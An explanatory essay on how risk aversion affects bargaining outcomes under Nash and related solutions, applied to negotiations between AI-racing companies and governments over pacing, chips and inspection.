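# Risk aversion as a bargaining disadvantage, and what it means for AI racing

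## What do rivals in an AI race bargain over, and how is a bargain modelled?

In an AI race, companies or governments each try to build more capable artificial intelligence before their rivals do. In 2026 the main contestants are a handful of American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, their Chinese competitors, and the governments of the United States and China. If the race is moving too fast to be safe, two rivals could both gain by agreeing on a safer course. But the rival that fears disaster more may have to make larger concessions for the safety that benefits both, such as accepting a slower programme or fewer chips. Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved a related theorem in economics in 1981. It connects a bargainer's dislike of risk with how tough an opponent that bargainer is, as Rausser and Simon (2016) recount in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*. Whether the theorem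 applies to AI depends on what the rivals are bargaining over and what happens to them if they fail to agree.

Here, racing means developing AI as fast as possible, and pacing means holding development to the speed at which safety work keeps up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asks that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm it. He distinguishes this from a halt. However, in July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned in a signed statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

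*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how much a leading and a following country might gain by slowing down together. At full speed, the leader takes 18 months to get from AI that automates the engineering of machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40 percent. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan treats them as a scenario, not as estimates. How the payoffs are structured matters more than the exact numbers. If both countries hold back, both face less danger and spend less on development, and neither falls behind the other. If only the leader stops, a follower six months behind catches up in a year.

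### The terms on the table

Rivals in an AI race bargain partly over how to divide the gains. In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a scenario for a joint American and Chinese regime summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth these generate. The two leading powers bargain over their relative position as much as over money. Both would raise a ceiling on AI capabilities at the same rate and at the same time. The scenario's creators think this enforced tie would suit China because it is behind, so a tie is already a concession by the United States.

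Rivals can also bargain over speed. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company may not use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five. The 14-day version that Anthropic has undertaken to try would, if it lasted, delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Rivals can easily haggle over the number of days, or over the size of a training run, the computation that produces a new model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes limits on new runs that range from a mild slowdown to a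 complete stop. Amodei argues for some such limit because going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" sacrifices little strategic advantage and may add a good deal of safety, as ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

The United States and China are already bargaining hard over access to chips. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that supply "significant volumes" of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under American arms embargoes, according to a CNN report relayed by ChinaTechNews.com (2026) in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China*. Eight days later China extended the suspension of its own ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that chipmakers need. The Straits Times (2026), in *China's Xi plays long game on US chip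 retaliation after Nvidia saga*, quoted a Chinese scholar who thought Beijing was keeping a "re-escalation switch" in case the next American move went further. The same article cites a forecast that rented data centres abroad would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. In July an American official told Congress that very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China even though exports had been approved, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*.

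Finally, rivals bargain over inspection. For companies, the proposal is to give outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has. Proposed inspection between states is more intrusive. *Plan A* would move chips into licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors, and it estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. Inspection makes the other terms believable, but it also uses up some of what the parties are dividing. In Gan's model, cooperation can last only while each country's gain from it at least covers the cost of monitoring the other closely enough to deter cheating. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so cheating gets quicker and deterring it becomes more expensive. In Gan's main example, cooperation is sustainable for 18.9 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months.

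Negotiators can trade these items against one another, such as inspections for chips or chips for speed, but they may refuse to. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which would leave chips out of the bargain.

### From a negotiation to a bargaining problem

The standard way to analyse such a complicated negotiation is to leave out most of the detail. The mathematician John Nash showed how, and *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) sets out the procedure. The analyst first lists the feasible agreements, meaning every deal the parties could carry out, however unreasonable. The analyst then identifies what each party gets if bargaining fails, called the disagreement point, and puts a number on how much each party values each of these outcomes. The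 result is a pair of numbers for each agreement and one more pair for no deal.

In an AI race, a feasible agreement is a package of terms, such as a 60-day waiting period on both sides, auditors in named data centres and a fixed quantity of chips. Both parties must consent to a package, but either can cause the no-deal outcome alone by refusing every package.

People disagree about what would happen without a deal. In Gan's model, both countries race. Lifland proposes that if talks fail, the United States should develop AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, which is a different outcome with a different level of danger. Another difficulty is that *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) covers only cases in which neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. AI rivals clearly can, since one company's runaway system could harm everybody. The natural fix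 is to specify in advance what each side would do without a deal, count all the resulting harm to each party in the no-deal outcome, and then apply the model. This is reasonable, but any mistake about the no-deal outcome will carry through to the model's results.

### Utility and attitudes to gambles

A party's utility is a set of numbers that express how much it values each outcome, not amounts of money or measures of pleasure. The numbers have to rank gambles as well as certain outcomes, because holding out for more is a gamble in which the other side may give way or the talks may collapse.

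Nash gives the example of a Mr Smith, who may know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, that he will get a Cadillac, or that a coin toss will decide between them. If Smith can rank all such prospects consistently, and a few further conditions hold, one can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the utility of any gamble is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible results. Smith prefers whichever prospect has the higher utility.

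The zero and the unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake*, an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, gives milk a utility of 4, coffee 8 and tea 10. This means that the drinker is indifferent between a sure coffee and a gamble with a two-thirds chance of tea and a one-third chance of milk, since two thirds of 10 plus one third of 4 is 8. It doesn't mean that coffee is twice as good as milk, because the zero is arbitrary. For the same reason, Nash could set the utility of no deal to zero for each party, so that any positive number measures a gain over having no deal.

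Suppose a party's utility for an amount is the square root of that amount, and it is offered a coin toss that yields 0 or 100. The utility of 0 is 0 and the utility of 100 is 10, so the toss has an expected utility of 5. A sure 25 also has a utility of 5, so the party is indifferent between the two, even though the toss yields 50 on average. It would swap the toss for a sure 30.

This is risk aversion, a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average. A risk-averse party's utility curve flattens as the amount grows. Here the first 25 units add 5 to utility, and the next 75 add only another 5. A risk-neutral party's utility is a straight line, so it is indifferent between a gamble and its average, and would want 50 to give up the toss.

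### Nash's four axioms

To work out which agreement the parties will reach, given the pairs of utilities, Nash laid down conditions, or axioms, that any sensible answer should meet, rather than trying to describe offers and counter-offers. The modern list has four axioms.

- Efficiency: the parties do not settle on a deal if some other deal would be better for both.
- Symmetry: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally. Nash took this to express equal bargaining skill.
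- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility does not change the deal. Nash built this into the set-up, and later authors list it with the rest.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some deals drop off the table, but the one the parties would have chosen is still there, they still choose it.

The last axiom is the contested one. Suppose two governments would have agreed on a 60-day waiting period, but then one government's favourite option, a much longer pause, becomes impossible. Under Nash's axiom, they still agree on 60 days. A critic can reply that the government that lost its best option now has a weaker claim. Kıbrıs describes a rival rule, due to Kalai and Smorodinsky, that considers the most each party could have hoped for.

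Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four axioms. This rule, called the Nash bargaining solution, selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' utility gains over the no-deal outcome.

The proof starts with the agreement that has the largest product of gains and rescales both utilities, as scale invariance allows, so that each party gains exactly 1 from it. No feasible pair of gains can add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that pair and (1, 1) could then yield a product greater than 1, and (1, 1) would not have the largest product. The feasible pairs therefore fit inside a larger, symmetric set whose outer edge is the line where gains add up to 2. In that larger set, efficiency and symmetry together require the answer to be (1, 1). When the extra deals are removed, (1, 1) is still available, so by the independence axiom it is still the answer.

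Nash's solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, not the sum, because the sum depends on the arbitrary units used to measure each side's utility. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack have no money and can only swap belongings. The solution is for Bill to give Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 units of utility and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the total from 17 to 18 but lower the product to 56. Tripling all of Jack's numbers would leave his preferences unchanged, yet the original swap would then have the higher total, by 27 to 26. The original swap has the higher product on either scale.

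### The even split

Suppose two risk-neutral parties are dividing 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. If one takes x, the other gets 100 − x, and the product of their gains is x(100 − x). A 90–10 division gives 900, a 70–30 division 2,100 and an even one 2,500. The slope of the product, 100 − 2x, is zero at x = 50, so an even split maximises the product. If both parties have the square-root utility from the coin toss, the product is the square root of the earlier one and also peaks at 50. This case can be solved without maximising the product because, as Rasmusen (2020) points out in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, efficiency and symmetry alone give 50–50 when the parties have the same utility function.

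The no-deal outcome can affect how much each party receives. If both parties are still risk-neutral, but one would have 20 units without a deal and the other would have nothing, the product becomes (x − 20)(100 − x), which is largest at x = 60. The first party then receives 60 and the other 40, but each gains 40 over having no deal. In the theory, a party's share is its part of the divisible gains, so each share is still one half.

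### A prediction or an arbitrator's rule

Nash meant the solution as a prediction of what rational bargainers would agree on. Others treat it as advice to an arbitrator who wants to be fair, but it has obvious weaknesses in that role. It takes the no-deal outcome as given, however unjust. INET borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen: workers facing unemployment may accept dreadful wages because the alternative is starvation, and the rule doesn't correct for that. The rule also doesn't account for who did what. Suppose two holidaymakers with identical tastes have a $100 bill that one of them picked up and that only the other, who has a passport, can exchange. The Nash solution is $50 each, though both may well think the finder deserves more. The country that built the leading AI models could object to an even split for the same reason.

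No arbitrator can impose terms on Washington and Beijing, so the predictive reading is the relevant one for an AI race. But it assumes efficiency, which rules out the failed negotiations that occur in practice. In Rasmusen's model, each side chooses how tough to be, and toughness wins a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. Two identical parties still split evenly, but in the simplest version their talks collapse half the time. Other versions bring the chance of collapse arbitrarily close to zero. Symmetry is also a strong assumption between unequal powers. Theorists who drop it give each party a weight for bargaining power, and a risk-neutral party with a weight of 0.6 against 0.4 takes 60 percent of the gains. An uneven bargain in the real world is therefore, on its own, poor evidence about either side's attitude to risk.

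The Nash assumption that fits AI worst is that each bargainer "has full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". Rivals in an AI race don't have this knowledge. When the United States tightened its chip rules in November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures, and a researcher at the ministry told reporters only that "we do have many options". Even people who publish their views at length leave others guessing. Lifland had to infer, from how rarely Amodei's second essay mentions international coordination, that Amodei thinks very low risk is achievable without it. Each side has to estimate the other's utility from speeches, budgets and export rules, all of which the other side can choose with the bargain in mind.

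## Why does the more risk-averse party get a smaller share?

Suppose for now that the two sides know each other's utilities. They are dividing 100 units, and each gets nothing without a deal. One is risk-neutral, and the other has the square-root utility from the earlier coin-toss example. They are otherwise identical, but under Nash's solution the risk-neutral party gets two thirds of the units and the risk-averse party gets one third.

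Holding out for a larger share risks the collapse of negotiations, and the more risk-averse party will give up more to avoid that risk. Risk aversion therefore affects the split even when the deal itself gives each party a known amount.

### The 1981 theorem

By the standard definition, one party is more risk-averse than another if it dislikes every gamble that the other dislikes, and dislikes it more. Equivalently, its utility is an increasing concave function k of the other party's utility, meaning that k always rises but flattens as it goes. If a risk-neutral party's utility for x units is x, taking the square root gives the utility of the cautious party in the example. This transformation changes how a party ranks gambles but not how it ranks sure amounts, since more is still better.

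Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved that if a party becomes more risk-averse, so that its utility changes from u to k(u), the opponent's utility under the Nash solution rises or stays the same. This holds the opponent, the possible agreements and the no-deal outcome fixed. The opponent's utility definitely rises if the utility curves are smooth and k bends everywhere. When the parties are dividing a fixed amount, the party that has become more risk-averse therefore gets a smaller share. Rausser and Simon restate this by saying that, of two bargainers facing the same opponent, the less risk-averse one is tougher, meaning it leaves that opponent with less.

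Driesen, Perea and Peters credit both Kannai (1977) and the 1981 paper with finding that Nash's solution favours the less risk-averse party. Roth (1979) also stated the result formally in a book on bargaining models. The result applies to agreements whose outcomes are certain. According to *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes* (Roth and Rothblum, 1982), risk aversion can improve a party's terms when an agreement could leave that party worse off than no deal.

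The 1981 paper also covers the rival rule that Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, which drops the independence axiom. A party's maximum is the most utility it could gain from a deal that leaves the other party no worse off than having no deal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the efficient agreement that gives both parties the same fraction of their maximum. In the example, each party's maximum is its utility from all 100 units, which is 10 for the square-root bargainer and 100 for the risk-neutral one. If the square-root bargainer gets 38.2 units and the risk-neutral one gets 61.8, each gets 61.8 percent of its maximum. The risk-averse party gets more than under Nash's solution, but still well under half the units.

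### The proof

Suppose the first party gets a fraction x of the prize, which gives it utility u(x), and the opponent gets the rest, which gives it utility v(1 − x). If both parties get zero utility from no deal, the Nash solution is the x that maximises u(x)v(1 − x).

Moving a sliver of the prize to the first party raises its utility by the proportion u′(x)/u(x) per unit moved, where u′ is the slope of its utility curve. The same move lowers the opponent's utility by the proportion v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x). The product keeps growing as long as the proportional gain is bigger than the proportional loss, so it peaks where they are equal:

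u′(x)/u(x) = v′(1 − x)/v(1 − x)

As x increases, the left side falls and the right side rises, so they meet only once.

Replacing u with k(u), where k is increasing and concave and k(0) = 0, makes the first party more risk-averse. By the chain rule, the left side becomes k′(u)u′/k(u). Because k starts at zero and flattens as it rises, its slope at any point is no greater than its average slope up to that point, so k′(u) is at most k(u)/u. The new left side is therefore at most u′/u, which was the old left side.

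At the old split, the first party's proportional gain from a slightly larger share is now smaller than the opponent's proportional loss. Moving some of the prize to the opponent raises the product, so the new solution gives the first party less. If k is not strictly concave or the curves have kinks, the split may stay the same, but it can't move in the first party's favour.

If the utilities are x^a and y^b, where y is the opponent's portion and the exponents are between 0 and 1, the condition becomes a/x = b/(1 − x), so the first party's share is a/(a + b). When a square-root bargainer faces a risk-neutral one, a is one half and b is 1, so the square-root bargainer gets one third. As a check, with 100 units to divide, the product of utilities is about 385 when the risk-averse party gets a third, compared with about 354 at an even split.

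The table shows how the share shrinks as a party facing a risk-neutral opponent becomes more risk-averse.

| Exponent a of the party's utility | Sure amount it values the same as a coin toss for 100 or nothing | Its share, Nash | Its share, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 39.7 | 42.9% | 45.0% |
| 0.5 | 25 | 33.3% | 38.2% |
| 0.25 | 6.3 | 20% | 27.6% |

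Only the difference between the parties matters here, which is why two square-root bargainers still split evenly.

The proof for the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is shorter. We scale both parties' utilities to run from 0 for no deal to 1 for the whole prize. Making one party more risk-averse applies a concave transformation to its utility, which keeps both endpoints fixed and raises every value in between. At the old split, that party now gets a larger fraction of its maximum utility than its opponent does. The solution requires these fractions to be equal, so the more risk-averse party must give up some of the prize.

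The Nash result does not depend on the symmetry axiom. De Koster, Peters and colleagues (1983), in *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions*, derived it from efficiency, scale invariance, independence of irrelevant alternatives and the condition that no party ends up worse off than without a deal.

The argument is by contradiction. Suppose that one party becomes more risk-averse and the opponent does worse. Rescale the party's new utility so that it matches the old one at no deal and at the new agreement. Between those two points, the new utility is at least as high as the old one. So the set of utility pairs made up of the no-deal point and the stretch of the old frontier between the two agreements fits inside both the old bargaining problem and the new one. This set contains both agreements, so by the independence axiom its solution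 must be both the old agreement and the new one, which is impossible because they differ.

The theorem therefore also holds when bargaining power is unequal. A party with a bargaining weight of 0.6 against 0.4 gets 60 percent when both sides are risk-neutral, but only about 43 percent if it has a square-root utility and the other side remains risk-neutral.

### Who concedes first

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen described the process behind these formulas in 1930, two decades before Nash. Suppose two parties have made incompatible demands. Each can accept the other's offer, or insist on its own demand and risk a breakdown. A party's risk limit is the highest chance of breakdown it will tolerate rather than accept the other's offer. Zeuthen proposed that the party with the lower risk limit makes the next concession.

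A party will hold out for its demand rather than accept the other side's offer if the chance of breakdown is below 1 − u(offer)/u(demand), where u is its utility. Suppose each side demands 60 of the 100 units and offers the other 40. A risk-neutral party will accept up to a one-third chance of breakdown, since 40 is two thirds of 60. A party with square-root utility will accept only about 18 percent, so it concedes first.

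John Harsanyi later showed that this process leads to Nash's solution. The party with the lower risk limit is always the one whose demand has the smaller product of utilities, so each concession moves the parties towards the largest product. When the square-root bargainer asks for 51 and its risk-neutral opponent offers 49, their risk limits are about 2 and 4 percent, so the cautious party is still under pressure to concede even though both proposals are close to an equal split. The limits match when the cautious party's share is around one third. If it asks for one unit more than a third and the opponent offers one unit less, each will accept a risk of about 3 percent.

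When the demand and offer are close, a party's risk limit is roughly the difference between them multiplied by u′/u, the ratio from the proof. The economists Aumann and Kurz called the inverse, u/u′, the fear of ruin. Foncel and Treich (2005) show in *Fear of Ruin* that when the chance of losing everything is small, a party will pay about that chance times u/u′ to eliminate it. To remove a 1 percent risk of losing 100 units, a risk-neutral party would pay 1 unit and a square-root bargainer about 2.

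At Nash's solution, the two parties' fears of ruin are equal. The risk-averse party, whose utility is the square root of its share, gets 33.3 units and the risk-neutral party gets 66.7. Each would pay about two thirds of a unit to remove a 1 percent chance that the deal falls through. At an even split, the risk-averse party would pay twice as much as the risk-neutral party, which could use that difference to extract a larger share.

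### A model with real breakdowns

In Zeuthen's account, the threat of breakdown drives the concessions, but the parties always agree. Rasmusen's model of toughness doesn't use Nash's axioms, and in it the talks can fail. In the simplest version, a party's share is its toughness divided by the two parties' total toughness, and the chance of breakdown is that total divided by 12.

Each party becomes tougher until the extra share is no longer worth the extra risk that the talks fail. This trade-off again depends on u′/u, since a party gains u′ from a little more and loses u if the talks fail. Rasmusen proves that the more risk-averse party gets the smaller share under quite general assumptions about how toughness affects the shares and the risk of breakdown.

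In Rasmusen's numerical example, two almost risk-neutral parties each choose a toughness of 3. One party is then made much more risk-averse, so that it would accept a sure 14 percent of the prize instead of a coin toss for all of it. That party cuts its toughness to 1.64, while its opponent reduces its own only slightly, to 2.79. The more risk-averse party's share falls to 37 percent. Nash's solution for the same utilities would give it about 30 percent, so risk aversion is a smaller disadvantage in Rasmusen's model.

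Caution is a disadvantage against a bolder opponent, but it also benefits the cautious party by making the talks fail only 37 percent of the time instead of half. In this model, if both parties are this risk-averse, each chooses a toughness of 1.10, they split the prize evenly, and the talks fail 18 percent of the time. Each then receives about 41 percent of the prize on average, counting failures as zero, compared with 25 percent for two almost risk-neutral parties.

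### Which gambles a party has to fear

The theorem covers cases where one party is more averse than the other to every gamble, which is rarely true of real bargainers. A government may dread failed talks but be quite relaxed about whether it gets 40 or 60 percent of the gains. Rausser and Simon show that the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining is fragile when parties can differ in this way.

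One version of the central example uses a desperate bargainer, which gets 90 percent of its total utility from the first 10 of the 100 units and 10 percent from the other 90, at an even rate within each range. It badly wants a deal but cares little about getting more than 10 units. In any gamble whose worst result is more than 10 units, this bargainer is risk-neutral, so it values a coin toss between 20 and 100 units at the average, 60. The square-root bargainer would accept about 52 in place of the same toss, which makes it the more cautious one by this test.

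Yet against a risk-neutral opponent, the desperate bargainer gets 10 units and the square-root bargainer gets 33, because the desperate bargainer is more averse to a chance of getting nothing. The desperate bargainer would give up a coin toss between 0 and 100 units for less than 6 units, whereas the square-root bargainer would want at least 25.

Rausser and Simon prove that such cases are easy to construct. For any bargainer and a threshold just above the no-deal outcome, there is another bargainer who is more averse to every gamble with results above that threshold, but who is tougher against every opponent under both Nash's solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They also show that, under Nash's solution, a party gets a smaller share if it becomes more averse to gambles among outcomes no better than the agreement it would otherwise have reached, whatever its attitude to gambles among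 better outcomes.

*Risk aversion for losses and the Nash bargaining solution* (Peters, 2021) gives an example of this effect. Two risk-neutral parties are splitting a prize evenly. One of them then becomes more averse to very bad results, so that each unit by which its share falls short of a quarter of the prize counts five times as much as before. Although its attitude to anything above a quarter is unchanged, including the half it was getting, its share falls from a half to a quarter.

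Dread of a bad result doesn't always reduce a party's share. Suppose the party thinks of half the prize as its due and counts every unit of shortfall below half twice. It still gets half, a result Peters credits to Shalev. The double weight makes failing to reach a deal worse, but it also doubles the value of each step from there up to half. Scale invariance cancels the doubling, so the opponent can't push the party below the even split. In Peters's first example, by contrast, the extra weight applies only near the bottom. This makes the first quarter of the prize far more valuable than the second, so the party will give up the second to protect the first.

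Risk aversion weakens a bargainer only when they see a small deal as much better than no deal, and a larger deal as only slightly better than a small one. Someone who refuses to buy volatile shares or always buys insurance may or may not have these preferences.

### Diminishing returns or dislike of risk?

A more basic objection is that Nash's model involves no risk, because it rules out breakdown. Rasmusen argues that the model's apparent risk aversion is just diminishing returns, and that the cautious party gets less because extra units are worth less to it. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, test this with a theory of choice that separates risk aversion from diminishing returns.

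In ordinary expected-utility theory, a single curve describes both how much a party values extra units and how much it dislikes gambles. In Menahem Yaari's 1987 theory, sure amounts count at face value, and caution appears in how a party weighs probabilities. A cautious party might, for example, square the probability of winning. A half chance of 100 units then counts as a quarter of 100, or 25, the same value the square-root bargainer gives it.

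Although the two value the coin toss identically, Yaari's cautious party gets an even split under Nash's solution. A sure 30 units is worth 30 both to it and to a risk-neutral opponent, and no lottery over divisions can make both better off. Their utilities therefore trade off one for one, and the product of those utilities, which Nash's solution maximizes, is largest at 50–50. Volij and Winter prove that this holds for any two risk-averse parties, however much their risk aversion differs. If both parties like gambles, the usual result reverses, and a party's share falls as it becomes keener on gambling.

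This seems to support Rasmusen's objection, but Volij and Winter also examine talks in which each rejected offer carries a fixed chance of ending negotiations for good, and there the disadvantage returns. A deal reached only after several rejections is a gamble, because the talks may end first. Yaari's cautious party, which squares probabilities, ranks such delayed deals exactly as a square-root bargainer would. As the chance of breakdown per rejection shrinks towards zero, the cautious party's share against a risk-neutral opponent again approaches one third.

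Dislike of gambles can therefore greatly reduce a party's share even without diminishing returns, provided that the talks can fail. Burgos, Grant and Kajii, in *Bargaining and boldness*, reach a related conclusion for a much wider range of attitudes to risk. They define a party's marginal boldness as its willingness to risk disagreement for a slightly better deal. Talks can also break down in their model, and as the risk of breakdown approaches zero, the parties settle on a deal at which their marginal boldness is equal.

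### When delay is the only cost

If talks are instead certain to continue until the parties agree, holding out only causes delay. Ariel Rubinstein analysed this case in 1982. In his model, the parties take turns proposing a division, and each rejection postpones the benefits. In equilibrium, the first proposal is just good enough for the other party to accept at once. When offers come in quick succession, two equally patient, risk-neutral parties split the benefits almost evenly.

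Roth showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion lowers a party's share in this game as well. If waiting a period reduces the utility of a deal by 1 percent, the delay is equivalent to losing 1 percent of the units for a risk-neutral party, but about 2 percent for a square-root bargainer. Its flatter curve makes it behave as if it were less patient. In *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* (2008), Kohlscheen and O'Connell derive a general formula for the division. For these two parties, the formula again gives the square-root bargainer one third.

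Kohlscheen and O'Connell also find an exception, in which a party's share grows as it becomes more risk-averse. This party already has an endowment worth 95 percent of the prize, its opponent is risk-neutral, and both discount the future at 1 percent a period. As the parameter that sets the party's risk aversion rises from 0 to 0.95, its share rises from 2 percent of the prize to about 4 percent.

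Even when the parameter is zero, so that both parties are risk-neutral and equally patient, the second party gets only 2 percent. This happens because delay in Kohlscheen and O'Connell's equations reduces the utility of the endowment as well as that of the deal. By waiting, the second party loses 1 percent of everything it has, not just 1 percent of a small share, so it has a strong incentive to settle.

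Raising the parameter makes the party's utility curve more concave, which should weaken the party's bargaining position. But it also shifts the curve sideways, so the endowment contributes less utility. Delay then hurts the party less, and this effect outweighs that of the added concavity. Roth's proof, like the proof for Nash's solution, requires a transformation that keeps the utility of getting nothing at zero. Here the utility of getting nothing from the bargain starts well above zero and falls as the party becomes more risk-averse. The ratio u′/u can therefore rise even though the curve has become more concave.

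The exception is mathematically correct, but it depends on the questionable assumption that a party receives its endowment only after reaching a deal. A party with a regular endowment would normally keep receiving it during the talks. If the equations included those payments, delay would reduce only the party's gain from the deal. That gain is zero when the party gets nothing from the bargain, so Roth's result would apply again.

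Osborne, in *The role of risk aversion in a simple bargaining model*, finds a reversal that doesn't depend on where zero lies. Two parties make fixed demands that add up to more than the total, and each can only wait or give in. Neither knows exactly how risk-averse the other is. More risk-averse individuals concede sooner. But if the two sides come from separate populations, such as employers and workers, an individual does worse when the other side becomes more risk-averse. This happens because, in equilibrium, each side concedes at a rate that leaves the other just willing to wait, and more risk-averse opponents are willing to wait only if the individual's own side concedes faster. When both parties come from the same population, greater risk aversion among potential opponents helps the less risk-averse individuals and doesn't affect the others.

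The disadvantage can also disappear when rivals fight over a prize instead of negotiating its division. Foncel and Treich describe a contest in which two rivals each turn part of their resources into arms. The winner takes a prize that depends on what both have left, and the loser gets nothing. If the prize depends equally on both rivals' remaining resources, the rival with more fear of ruin arms more heavily and is more likely to win.

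## Does fear of an AI catastrophe weaken a bargainer in the same way?

A party can fear an AI catastrophe without being risk-averse in the sense of the 1981 theorem. The theorem concerns how much a party prefers a larger share to a smaller one, but a catastrophe could harm both parties however they divide the gains. Fear of such a catastrophe weakens a bargainer if a deal would make it less likely, but gets the bargainer a larger share if a deal would make it more likely.

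### Four meanings of fear

Someone who says that a government or company fears catastrophe may mean any of these things:

- Its utility flattens as its share grows, so it prefers a modest share for certain to a gamble on a large one.
- It thinks a catastrophe is more likely than its rival does.
- It thinks a catastrophe would be worse than its rival does.
- It agrees with its rival about the likelihood and the harm, but has a stronger dislike of gambles that could end terribly.

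The theorem covers only utility that flattens as a party's share grows, which reduces the share that party gets even when the prize endangers nobody. A party can think a catastrophe more likely, judge it to be worse, or dislike terrible gambles more without changing how it compares one share with another. These attitudes change how much it values a deal and having no deal, and its share depends on the gap between the two.

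In ordinary expected-utility theory, one number reflects both how bad a party thinks a catastrophe would be and how much it dislikes gambles that risk one. Give a party a utility of 0 for surviving with none of the prize, 1 for getting all of it, and −k for a catastrophe. Then k is the party's catastrophe cost, measured in units of the whole prize. (This k is unrelated to the function k in the proof of the theorem.) A party with k = 3 is indifferent between surviving with nothing and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of the whole prize and a one-quarter chance of catastrophe. With k = 1, it would accept a one-half chance of catastrophe, and in general it would accept a chance of up to 1/(1 + k). A party may turn down a riskier gamble because it thinks extinction is extremely bad or because it hates staking so much on chance, but its k is the same in either case because its choices are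 the same.

Theories in which people distort probabilities can separate curved utility from pessimism. A pessimistic party might treat a 10 percent chance of disaster as if it were 30 percent. In *The Effect of Decision Weights in Bargaining Problems*, Peters and Köbberling (2000) found that under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, in a large class of problems, a party does better if its opponent's utility becomes more curved, but worse if its opponent becomes more pessimistic about probabilities. They found no regular pattern for Nash's solution.

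### A model with a shared catastrophe

A simple model, with numbers that are illustrative rather than estimates, shows how the harm from a catastrophe affects the split. Two parties bargain over a prize of 1. The probability of catastrophe is q if they make a deal and p if they race. Each expects to get w from a race that ends without catastrophe. A catastrophe would do harm k₁ to the first party and k₂ to the second. Both value a share in proportion to its size, which removes the effect of flattening utility.

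If party 1 gets a share x, the deal is worth (1 − q)x − qk₁ to it, and the race is worth (1 − p)w − pk₁. Its net gain from the deal is therefore

(1 − q)x + (p − q)k₁ − (1 − p)w

Party 2's net gain has the same form, with 1 − x in place of x and k₂ in place of k₁. Because the parties trade utility one for one, Nash's solution gives them equal net gains. Party 1's share is therefore:

x = 1/2 − (p − q)(k₁ − k₂) / (2(1 − q))

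The prospects from racing, w, cancel out because they are the same for both sides. This leaves the difference between the parties' catastrophe costs, multiplied by the amount of danger that the deal removes. The more fearful party therefore loses some of its share in proportion to that reduction in danger. The parties split the prize evenly if they are equally afraid, however great their fear, or if the deal leaves the danger unchanged, even if one is terrified and the other is calm.

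The table shows the share that a party with a catastrophe cost of 3 gets when it bargains with a party whose cost is 1. These shares hold if both parties find racing unattractive enough to want the deal.

| Chance of catastrophe in a race (p) | Chance of catastrophe under the deal (q) | More fearful party's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 5% | 44.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 55.6% |
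| 0% | 10% | 61.1% |

### When the race is dangerous

In the table's first row, the race is risky and the deal is safe. Suppose each side also expects 0.4 of the prize from a race that ends well. Racing is then worth 0.06 to the more fearful party and 0.26 to the other. The more fearful party has the worse alternative to a deal, so it settles for 40 percent of the prize.

Yet the deal leaves the fearful party much better off. It gains 0.34, of which 0.30 comes from escaping the danger and only 0.04 from getting more of the prize than it expected from racing. The other party also gains 0.34, but 0.24 of that comes from the prize and 0.10 from safety. An observer who counted only chips or money would overlook the gain in safety and think that the fearful party had bargained badly.

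If the fearful party's loss from a catastrophe were 11 instead of 3, its share would fall to zero. It would still sign, because removing a 10 percent chance of catastrophe would be worth 1.1 to it, more than the whole prize.

A higher estimate of the probability of catastrophe works in much the same way. Suppose both parties have a catastrophe cost of 1, but one thinks a race carries a 30 percent chance of catastrophe and the other thinks 10 percent. The more worried party gets 36 percent of the prize. That is slightly less than the 40 percent it would get if its catastrophe cost were three times as high instead, because it also thinks it is less likely to enjoy what it wins in a race. But new evidence could bring the two estimates together, while it may not change how bad either party thinks extinction would be.

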